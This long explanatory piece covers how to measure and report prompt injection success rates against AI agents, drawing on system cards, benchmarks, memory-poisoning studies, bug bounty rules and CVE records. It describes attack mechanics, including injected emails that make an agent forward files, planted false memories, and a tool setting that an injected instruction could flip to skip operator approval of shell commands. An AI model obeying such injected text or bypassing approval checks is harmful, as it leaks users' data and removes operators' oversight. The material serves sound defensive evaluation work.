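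VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

By July the attack success rates were much lower, though on a different benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent.

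The last column of this table gives the result that the repeated-attempt formula would predict if every case had the average one-attempt rate.

| Model tested | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction from a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
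| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The prediction is too high in every row. The tests differ too much to compare rows, but each row suggests that a minority of cases accounts for most of the successes.

A low average success rate can hide a weak scenario. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test of Claude Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If the 2.0 per cent is an average over those scenarios, it could come from a single scenario in which an attacker has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, with no successes in the other 27. Each attempt in the weak scenario would then succeed about 5.3 per cent of the time, which also gives the reported one-attempt average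 of 0.2 per cent. A few moderately weak scenarios would fit the figures as well. A company whose agent works in a weak scenario would learn little about its risk from the average.

There is some evidence of this kind of concentration in a newer model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger models in its family, and that most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen.

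OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of measure. It gives an estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan competitions held earlier in 2026.

Astra's 8.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI got different results for the same model. For attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's card reported a success rate of 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's reported 27.0 per cent within the same number. Both companies used Gray Swan attacks, but OpenAI's set was larger, and the settings may have differed in other ways. Claude Opus 5's rate was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's in Anthropic's results, and Astra's was about a third of it in OpenAI's, which may mean that Claude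 Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Astra. To establish that, both models would have to be run on the same attacks with the same safeguards.

OpenAI's card also reports an internal test in which the share of queries where the model resisted an injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, compared with about three on the Gray Swan attacks. One reason may be that the internal test used GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside the company and are probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attackers. But they were also a fixed set written before Astra's release, so they do not show what people could do after studying Astra itself.

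Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Success rates as low as those above make such comparisons imprecise. If each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would produce two successes on average, and one model could easily have twice as many as another by chance.

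The meaning of a success rate also depends on what the developer divided by. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic says that it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the success rate as a percentage of all attacks. A rate of 1 per cent could therefore mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or that it succeeded on all 100 attempts in one environment out of 100 and never in the others. The share of environments with at least one success would be 100 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

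A result of zero successes needs the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on that model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will face, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, by the rule of three. This is a strong result for a browser agent, but it falls well short of showing that browser-based prompt injection is solved.

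### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A popular agent may read millions of emails, far more than any developer can test, so developers have to extrapolate. The three figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show that extrapolation is uncertain even from ten attempts to 100. Suppose a tester knew only the rates for one attempt and for ten. If she assumed that every attempt had the same chance of success, and set that chance to match the result for ten attempts, she would predict a success rate of 98 per cent within 100. If she assumed instead that the share of cases with no successful attack shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in attempts, she would predict 54 per cent. The reported figure was 63 per cent.

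Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information from each query than whether it succeeded. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both fail in a small test even though one has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The rule of three treats these failures alike, but a forecast can use the difference between the two probabilities.

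For a specific output, developers can calculate this chance from the scores that the model gives to each token, without waiting for the output to appear. For behaviours that can take many forms, they have to sample repeatedly. The method then looks only at the queries with the highest probabilities and fits a curve to how quickly such queries become rarer. If p is the highest probability that a developer should expect among n queries, the curve has the form

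−ln p = c × n^(−b)

where c and b are constants estimated from the test. As n grows, −ln p shrinks and p rises.

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test queries has a success probability, p, of one in a million and that b is 0.1. A million queries would be 1,000 times as many, and 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.5, so −ln p for the worst query should fall by half, from 13.8 to 6.9. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Someone who found that query and repeated it 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, even though no query in the original test would have looked dangerous.

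Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A simple count of failures has a much narrower range. Finding no failures in 1,000 test queries supports only a ceiling of 0.3 per cent on the average failure rate and gives no estimate for the worst query.

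The forecast depends on a few extreme values, so errors in those values matter most. If a judge misclassifies the answers to one query and overestimates its probability, that query may determine much of the curve. The curve may also bend beyond the tested range, so a good fit to the first 1,000 queries does not guarantee a good forecast for the next million.

The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. That may be roughly true of employees' ordinary messages to an email agent, at least until the job or the model changes. But an attacker can learn from each failure and may write a message unlike any in the test. The forecast is therefore more useful for attacks when the test queries come from an attacker of known strength, and even then it applies only to more attempts by that attacker.

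## How memory, context and configuration change the evidence

Suppose the email agent keeps notes between sessions, and one note lists the attacker's address as a trusted contact. With that note in memory, the injected message works in 40 of 50 trials. The tester then resets the memory and runs 50 more trials, and the message never works. The attack success rate over all 100 trials is 40 per cent, but the rate was 80 per cent with the note and zero without it. The overall rate also depends on how the tester divided the trials. If she had run 90 with the note and 10 without it, it would have been about 72 per cent.

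Each half of the test gives a conditional rate, meaning the success rate in one stated condition. With the note, the rate is 80 per cent, with an exact interval of 66 to 90 per cent. Without it, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5.8 per cent. To get a rate for ordinary use, she also needs to know how often a session contains the note:

rate per session = (share with the note × rate with it) + (share without the note × rate without it)

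If 2 per cent of sessions contain the note by chance and the attack never works without it, the overall success rate per session is 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about the success rate without the note. Fifty failures can't rule out a rate of 5.8 per cent in the other 98 per cent of sessions, which would bring the overall rate to 7.3 per cent. After 300 failures in 300 trials without the note, the highest overall rate not ruled out would be 2.6 per cent. The tester therefore learns more about the average session by adding trials without the note than by adding trials with it.

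The average session matters much less if the attacker can plant the note. An attacker who always plants it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and one who plants it in 60 per cent of attempts succeeds 48 per cent of the time. Anyone who reports only the 1.6 per cent figure is assuming that the attacker waits for the note to appear by chance.

### The parts of state

Memory is one of several things that can change the result while the attack stays the same.

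| Part of the state | How it could change the email test |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The agent has already agreed to send files outside the company |
| Stored memory | A note lists the attacker's address as a trusted contact |
| Retrieved documents | A search brings up the company's rule against sending files outside |
| Tool results | The mailbox search fails, so the agent never reads the injected message |
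| Permissions | The mail server blocks outside addresses |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions require approval before forwarding |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unusual actions more likely |
| Model version | An update changes how the agent reacts to the same text |
| Server load | Other people's requests slightly alter the model's calculations |

An attacker may be able to influence the conversation, memory, documents and tool results, so the tester should look for the worst state an attacker could create. The developer chooses the permissions, system prompt, sampling settings and model version, so the tester should use the values customers will get. Nobody controls server load during the test, and its effect is easy to overlook.

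### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Most hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. The same request can therefore get slightly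 different scores at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice.

If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same answers, but a single user can't control what everyone else sends, so the same prompt can get different answers. Engineers often blame this variation on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, but Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for the calculations that produce a model's answers.

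To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model for a short account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change also slowed the model. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the new software.

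Load is one hardware-related cause of different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also change the answers. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning. An agent's run is also long, so there are probably many points at which this can happen.

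A tester who sets the temperature to zero therefore still has to repeat her trials. If she makes the system fully deterministic, 20 identical runs count as one trial, and 20 successes do not support the interval of 83 to 100 per cent that 20 independent successes would. They show only that the attack works in one exact state, and changing a single word in the mailbox might stop it. Deterministic software is useful for replaying a run to find out what went wrong. To estimate a success rate, the tester should use the temperature that customers use.

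### What counts as one trial

Suppose an expert sends the email agent a hundred probes in one conversation, basing each on the agent's last reply. Kaur counts this as one campaign and therefore one trial, just as a search for new attacks counts once however many messages it involves. A second trial requires rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with no shared state and a different operator or random seed.

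The choice of unit makes a large difference when the agent resists. A hundred independent failures would show that the success rate per trial is below 3 per cent, whereas one failed campaign shows only that the success rate per campaign is below 95 per cent. Kaur considers counting the wrong unit the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse her formulas to their own advantage.

Some tests fall between these extremes. A tester might open ten sessions and send ten prepared messages in each, without adapting them. The messages in one session share a conversation and a memory, so their results will tend to be similar. The design effect, the correction used earlier for families of similar prompts, also applies to sessions. With m = 10 messages in each session and a ρ (the similarity of results within a session) of 0.5, the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ is 5.5, so the 100 messages carry about as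 much information as 18 independent trials. They would count as 100 trials if ρ were 0 and as ten if it were 1.

A tester can estimate ρ from how unevenly the successes are spread across sessions. Suppose 20 of the 100 turns succeed, with 8, 6, 4 and 2 successes in four of the sessions and none in the other six. The variance of these ten counts is about 8.9. If the turns were independent, it would be about 1.6 (10 × 0.2 × 0.8). The ratio is 5.6, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. Ten sessions give only a rough estimate, but it is much better than assuming independence.

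This method fails when no turn succeeds, because there is no variation to measure. The tester then has to take ρ from earlier tests or assume the worst. With a ρ of 0.5, no successes in 100 turns supports a ceiling of about 15 per cent. If she counts only the ten sessions, the ceiling is 26 per cent. Kaur notes that using a corrected sample size in the ordinary formulas is an approximation, and for published results recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to differ between groups.

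Her historical example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. The company tested 328 harmful prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of them, or 1.2 per cent, with an exact interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not say how many of those were harmful. If it flagged a prompt whenever at least one of the five was harmful, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 per cent per response. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would experience.

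### Longer conversations

Many safety benchmarks send a model one message and score one reply. Attackers can continue the conversation, and tests that allow this often report much higher success rates. In Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models. The average attack success rate was 13.11 per cent with single messages and 64.21 per cent with conversations.

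This comparison changes several things at once. The single-message tests used 1,024 prompts from Cisco's database. In the conversations, another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, pursued 96 prepared goals, adapted to the target's replies and judged the outcome. The conversations typically lasted five to ten turns, which gave the attacker several chances in each trial. Seven independent chances at 13.11 per cent each would produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time, so extra attempts alone could account for the average success rate in the conversations.

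They do not explain the results for individual models, however. By the same calculation, Google's Gemma 3 1B should have risen from 15 to 69 per cent, but it rose only to 26. Microsoft's Phi-4 should have risen from 6 to 37 per cent, but it reached 54. Something about the conversations affected these models differently, though the experiment can't show what. The number of conversations behind each rate is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 499 across all models, but testing 96 goals with five strategies each would require 480 for every model.

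A test that isolates the effect of conversation has to present the same attack both as a single message and as a conversation. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this with models that are now obsolete and found average success rates of 21.0 per cent for single messages and 24.1 per cent for conversations. Individual attacks showed larger differences. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 per cent worked only as a conversation, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3 per cent worked only as a single message. With GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation.

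A more recent benchmark, *MultiBreak* (2026), reports that success rises with the number of turns, by up to 44.8 per cent for six-turn conversations. That figure comes from the five categories of request with the lowest single-message success rates. Categories chosen for a low score tend to score higher when measured again, so the selection probably exaggerates the increase.

Attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often than single messages against some models and less often against others. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated Cisco's comparison of the two on 15 closed models. Moving from single messages to conversations raised the attack success rate from 18.10 to 73.35 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from about 64 to 28.87 per cent for Amazon's Nova Lite. A tester therefore can't predict the result of a conversation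 by applying a standard multiplier to a single-message result.

The same study tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, both of which xAI offered to customers. With everything else the same, the success rate in conversations was 88.30 per cent with reasoning off and 43.47 per cent with it on. A success rate reported without the reasoning setting could therefore be wrong by a factor of two for a customer who uses the other setting. Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and filters of finished products, so either figure could change in deployment.

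Their conversation results also show why the unit of a trial matters. The 6,986 attacks come from 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 each, but the published margins of error treat every attack as independent. If ρ, the correlation between attacks in the same conversation, were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.9 and the margins should be 1.7 times as wide. The change in Grok's rate is far too large for this to matter, but the gap between GPT-5.4 (24.68 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20 per cent) is not. Assuming the attacks were divided evenly between models, that gap would be clearly significant if attacks were independent, but just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level if ρ were 0.5.

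### Where the agent is in its task

An attack can also fail because the agent never reaches the injected text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Pays the Price?* using StakeBench, a test in which agents shop in a working copy of an online store that contains malicious reviews. In one experiment, they changed only the page on which an agent called BrowserUse began. The attack succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time when the agent started at the homepage and had to complete the whole task, compared with 97.2 per cent when it started at the injected text.

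Judging from the logs, the researchers think the agent was equally easy to mislead in both cases but often failed at the shopping task before reaching the text in the review. If so, the full-task rate is the chance of reaching the text multiplied by the chance of obeying it, and the agent reached the text in about 73 per cent of full runs (0.73 × 0.972 ≈ 0.71).

The right figure for someone using this agent today is 70.8 per cent. But an update that made the agent better at shopping, and no better at resisting injected text, would push the rate towards 97.2 per cent. A developer who saw only the full-task rates might conclude that the update had made the model less resistant. An update that broke the agent's search function would lower the rate and could look like a security fix. Testers can distinguish these effects from real changes in resistance by recording whether the agent read the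 injected text in each trial.

The content around an attack can also affect whether it succeeds. Another StakeBench experiment kept the malicious review the same and changed the star rating beside it. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the attack succeeded 55.56 per cent of the time when the rating matched the review and 19.44 per cent when it contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 86.11 per cent in both cases. The lower GPT-5 figure offers little reassurance, because an attacker who writes a review also chooses its rating.

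StakeBench also shows that the effects of changing the model and changing the agent do not simply add up. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 26.92 percentage points in the NanoBrowser agent but by only 0.86 points in BrowserUse, so the effect measured in one agent would not have predicted the effect in the other. Wang, Li and colleagues ran each case three times per configuration, which they consider enough to compare configurations but too few to calculate a confidence interval for each type of attack. If an attack failed in all three runs of a single case, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate would still be 63 per cent.

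### Attacks that persist in memory

An attack on an agent's memory succeeds only if the agent stores the attacker's text, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports how often the agent stores the malicious instruction and, among those cases, how often the instruction influences a later session. If those rates are 90 and 50 per cent, the whole attack works 45 per cent of the time. The paper uses "attack success rate" to mean only the storage rate, so a reader could easily mistake it for the rate at which harm occurs.

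How often the later stages succeed depends on what the user asks for next. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers planted false memories to influence a model's behaviour. The whole attack succeeded 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when the user's later request was related to the planted memory, but only 0.0 to 1.0 per cent of the time when it was unrelated. An average over both kinds of request would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

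The same researchers tested publicly available assistants and got the target memory into ChatGPT-5.4 in 24 of 25 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25, and Kimi K2.6 in 22 of 25. These counts cover only storage, so they do not show how often the assistants would have acted on the memories.

Legitimate memories can change the result too. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports an attack on a Llama model that succeeded 52.94 per cent of the time at baseline. The rate fell to zero once the agent had accumulated correct memories of similar tasks, even when it had accepted the false entry. The attack worked better when the agent retrieved ten memories for each request than when it retrieved three. A tester who starts with an empty memory could therefore overestimate the risk to people who have used the agent for months. In the email example, she would underestimate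 it, because the note that makes the attack work would be missing.

How the tester plants a memory entry also affects the success rate. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's target between 54.67 and 66.87 per cent of the time. Entries that arrived through a tool or another agent had more effect than entries from the user. A tester who types the false note into the email agent's chat window may therefore get a lower rate than an attacker who delivers it by email.

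### Snapshot, reset, replay

To find out which part of the state is responsible for a success, a tester needs to be able to return to the same state and change one thing. For the email agent, the procedure would be:

1. Before the first trial, save a snapshot of the mailbox, the memory, the conversation, the permissions and every setting, along with the exact model version.
2. Restore the snapshot before each trial, and compare the restored memory and files with the saved copies.
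3. Replay the recorded attack without rewording it, enough times to estimate the rate in that state.
4. Change one part of the state, run the same number of trials, and alternate between the two versions so that a change in server load or an unannounced update affects both.

Resetting an agent's memory often doesn't show which stored item an attack depends on. When the tester cleared the email agent's memory, she removed everything it had stored, not just the suspicious note, so the fall from 40 successes to none doesn't prove that the note was responsible. She should restore the original snapshot and delete only the note. If the attack then fails, the note was necessary in that state. She can also add only the note to an empty memory. If the attack then works, the note is enough without the other memories.

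Resets can also leave malicious content in memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes persistence, where the original malicious entry stays in memory, from propagation, where the agent copies its content into new entries or rewrites harmless ones to include it. If the email agent has summarised the false note in its record of yesterday's work, deleting the note leaves the summary behind. The next trial would start from a contaminated state, and the tester might conclude that the attack works without memory. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack avoids this problem if the snapshot covers every place where the agent can write.

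A tester can replay a conversation in two ways. She can resend the attacker's messages and let the agent generate new replies, which measures how often the script works from the beginning. Or she can restore the conversation to just before the failure, including the agent's earlier replies, and repeat only the last step. If the agent reaches that point in 10 per cent of conversations and then fails 60 per cent of the time, the first method gives a rate of 6 per cent and the second 60 per cent. The second rate is more useful for studying the failure, and the first for predicting how often the script will succeed.

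Changing one factor at a time keeps the work manageable but can miss the effects of combinations, as the StakeBench results for NanoBrowser and BrowserUse suggest. Nine parts of state with two settings each have 512 combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 25,600 trials. Testing a baseline and nine single changes would take 500 trials. A tester could start with those and then try combinations of the few factors that made a difference, especially factors an attacker can influence.

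### When the tester cannot restore the state

Researchers outside the company often can't take a snapshot of the system's state. A hosted assistant may hide its system prompt, summarise its memories in ways the user can't see, or switch to a new model version overnight. A verified success still supports an existence claim about the system as it was at that time, if the records are good enough for someone else to check. But the researcher can't give a success rate for that state, because she can't run a second trial from it.

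A tester may be able to estimate the attack's average success rate over the states that users encounter. She could run one trial in each of many separate accounts, spread over several days and times of day, and describe how she set up the accounts. The result would apply to similar accounts during that period. New accounts are a poor substitute for old ones if the attack depends on memory, and many accounts created by one person may be too similar to count as independent.

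Failure to reproduce the attack is weak evidence in this situation that the report was wrong. Suppose the trusted-contact note appears in 2 per cent of sessions and the attack works 80 per cent of the time when it does. A developer who tries the attack in 50 randomly chosen sessions has a 45 per cent chance of seeing no success, even if nothing has changed. It would take 186 sessions to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If the developer uses newly created accounts, none of which contain the note, the attack may never work, however many sessions they try. Before rejecting the report, the developer should search the company's own logs for the memory that the agent retrieved in the original run, which the researcher may have had no way to see.

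## What bounty programmes, testing guides and vulnerability records require

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses in its products. The company's staff check each report, usually by trying to repeat the attack, before deciding whether to pay. A researcher whose attack works in one trial out of twenty therefore needs to know how often the company expects it to work. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often involve probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

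### OpenAI's 50 per cent condition

OpenAI (2026) set an explicit reproduction threshold when it announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March. The programme covers abuse and safety risks, including some that don't count as security vulnerabilities. One category is for attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. For these attacks, "the behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time." An attack that makes the email agent forward a file once in twenty trials would not qualify.

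The announcement sets no percentage for the other categories. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, the researcher has to show that the harm is plausible and material. If the email agent leaked files in 7 per cent of ordinary runs, with nobody attacking it, a researcher could apparently report the leaks without showing that they happen half the time.

OpenAI's announcement does not define an attempt, and whether an attack passes can depend on the definition. Suppose each injected email works 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A researcher who sends one email per trial is far below the threshold. If she sends 14 per trial and counts the trial as a success if any of them works, she will succeed in about 51 per cent of trials.

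The announcement doesn't specify a starting state either. The email attack that depended on a trusted-contact note in memory would pass if the researcher could include the note in the starting state, but would fail if OpenAI's staff tried it on a new account.

The number of attempts is also unspecified, and three successes in five would not show that the true rate is above 50 per cent. Until a company settles these points, a researcher should state her definition of a trial, her starting state and her full count of successes and failures, so that the company's staff can at least repeat the same test.

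### Reproducibility without a number

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised on 20 October 2026, requires a vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product, but it does not specify a success rate or number of attempts. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time is reproducible in the sense that anyone who repeats it often enough will probably see it work, but a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing only failures. The result of the review may therefore depend on how many times the reviewer tries the attack.

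Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which presumably lets its staff look up the original exchange. That could help a researcher whose attack rarely succeeds, because the company could check the successful run in its own records without reproducing it.

Good documentation greatly increases the reward. Microsoft classes prompt injection as inference manipulation, a category in which a complete report of a critical flaw earns $8,000 and an incomplete one $800. The penalty for poor documentation was smaller at a hacking event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, where Microsoft offered $2,000 for even a low-quality report of a critical flaw in the same category.

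Microsoft's general rules, the *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms last updated on 20 November 2026), ask for steps that reproduce the problem on a fresh install. This is difficult for attacks that depend on state. A fresh install of the email agent would have no trusted-contact note, so the attack would fail. The guidelines also ask for any special configuration, and the researcher should list the note there. She should also show how an attacker could plant it, because the Copilot rules exclude vulnerabilities that need extensive or unlikely user actions.

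If the staff still can't reproduce the attack, the researcher can ask for one re-review within 30 days and supply new information. A log of the successful run and a larger set of trials would help more than pointing out that language models are unpredictable.

Microsoft decides severity mainly by impact. Under its classification for AI systems, a prompt injection is critical if it can steal another user's data without any user interaction, and important if it needs some, such as a click. The email attack's rating would depend on whether asking for a summary counts as interaction. Staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a low success rate might lower the rating, but the classification has no formula for this.

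Microsoft applies a different standard in the classification to attacks that infer private information from a model's answers, such as whether someone's records were in the training data. It recognises a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. The difference is reasonable because a guess no better than chance is worthless, whereas one successful attempt to forward a file gives the attacker the whole file.

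Microsoft doesn't normally pay Copilot awards for some kinds of report, however often the attack works. These include injections that affect only the attacker, cases where the model only appears to run code, and types of vulnerability for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations.

Anthropic asks bounty hunters for detailed reports with reproducible steps, and does not pay for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Read literally, this condition applies to the report, not to the attack's success rate. A researcher could meet it with a complete snapshot and twenty logged trials, even if most reruns failed. The condition now covers more reports because Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and directs reporters to the bounty.

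Reliability matters more in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which looks for universal jailbreaks. The company defines these as general techniques that reliably make a model violate its policies, whatever the request. A technique that worked only once, on one request, would not fit this definition.

Google launched a reward programme for AI products in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two qualifying examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Both specify an outcome but no success rate, and the second closely resembles the email agent's leak. Google also has a programme for abuse risks, where people use a product's normal features to cause harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe these risks as often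 inherent in a feature and call for protections against exploitation at scale, so the number of attempts an attacker makes is part of the problem.

### Testing guidance

Testers who work for a developer need a basis for choosing the number of trials, even though they don't have to satisfy a bounty programme. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, lists prompt injection as CWE-1427. The entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, advises developers to "perform testing of the same test case several times" because the results are non-deterministic. It also advises retesting whenever they use a new model or update a model's weights.

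The entry leaves the number of trials to the tester and does not require a success rate. Repeated trials also cannot achieve its stated aim of ensuring that troublesome behaviour "is not possible". Five trials without a successful attack count as "several", but they support only the claim that the success rate is below 45 per cent. The advice on retesting is also too narrow, because a new tool, a changed permission or a stored memory can alter the result while the model stays the same.

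CAISI's 2025 experiment on agent hijacking is a better guide to reporting, because it gave success rates for both one attempt and 25 attempts. But CAISI chose 25 for that experiment, so a tester should calculate her own number of trials from the success rate she wants to rule out.

### What vulnerability records contain

A CVE record is a public entry for one known vulnerability in a particular product. It is mainly meant to help people check whether their version is affected and find a fix. GCVE, a database of such records, lists 19 under CWE-1427. Ten of them, published between May and October 2026, cover products including GitLab, Microsoft Edge for iOS and the coding tool Eclipse Theia. None of the ten gives a success rate or number of trials.

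Vulnerability records have fields that a reader might mistake for a success rate. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a note on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and whether an attacker could automate the attack, but neither field indicates how many attempts would succeed. For the programming aid Context7, CISA recorded no exploitation, although the record links to a researcher's page and labels it an exploit.

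Vulnerability records can also omit the conditions for success. According to GitLab's record, an authenticated user could inject content into an agent's instructions "under certain conditions", but the record does not list them. Microsoft describes the Edge flaw in one sentence, without explaining how the attack works. Readers can learn from these records that they should update, but not how to repeat either attack.

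Many of these records omit a rate for a good reason. A developer who uses an agent toolkit may choose the model, write its instructions and decide what it can read, and all of these affect how often an injection succeeds. A single percentage would describe one combination and might mislead developers with a different set-up. The record could still give the rate for one stated set-up and link to the test.

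Many of the records also describe a defect that does not depend on the model's unpredictability. MCP Calculate Server, which does calculations for AI agents, ran mathematical expressions as code without checking them. Any malicious expression that reached it could run, whether or not a model had been tricked into sending it. In Eclipse Theia, opening a malicious project automatically loaded files that could replace the agent's instructions. In nnU-Net, an image-analysis tool, anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its text was always inserted into the prompt of an agent that could run commands, although the agent might have ignored the text.

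CVE records also omit some successful attacks, so the absence of a record is poor evidence that nobody has broken an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan on three agents that work with GitHub. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500, and Google an undisclosed amount, but none of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

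### Separating the model's compliance from a broken check

Two flaws in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools show why a tester should measure the parts of an attack separately. Strands is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its shell tool lets an agent run commands on its host computer and normally prompts the operator to approve each one.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) explains how an attacker could bypass this approval. The model could change a setting in the tool, non_interactive, that turned off the approval request. Malicious text in something the agent read could cause the model to send a command with the setting on, which would then run without the operator's approval. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0.

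The success rate of the whole attack is the product of two rates:

rate of unapproved commands = chance that the model sends the malicious call × chance that the tool then skips approval

The first depends on the model, the wording and the state, and a tester has to estimate it from repeated trials. The second was effectively 100 per cent in the vulnerable version, because the tool followed the setting. If the model complied 5 per cent of the time, unapproved commands would also run 5 per cent of the time.

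A tester can check the second part without the model by turning the setting on and calling the tool directly with a harmless command. If the command runs without approval, the check is broken, and repeating the test in the same configuration should give the same result. One success of the full attack is still useful because it shows that an attacker's text can lead a real model to make the call, but the tester doesn't need a high compliance rate to prove that the check fails.

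The same separation makes it easier to test a repair. Twenty failed trials of the full attack would be weak evidence that the repair works, but a direct call to the tool shows whether it still accepts the setting from the model, and the code shows why. After the repair, the model may comply as often as before, but the operator gets a request for approval. The repair restores this check, though an operator who approves every request out of habit could still let the command through.

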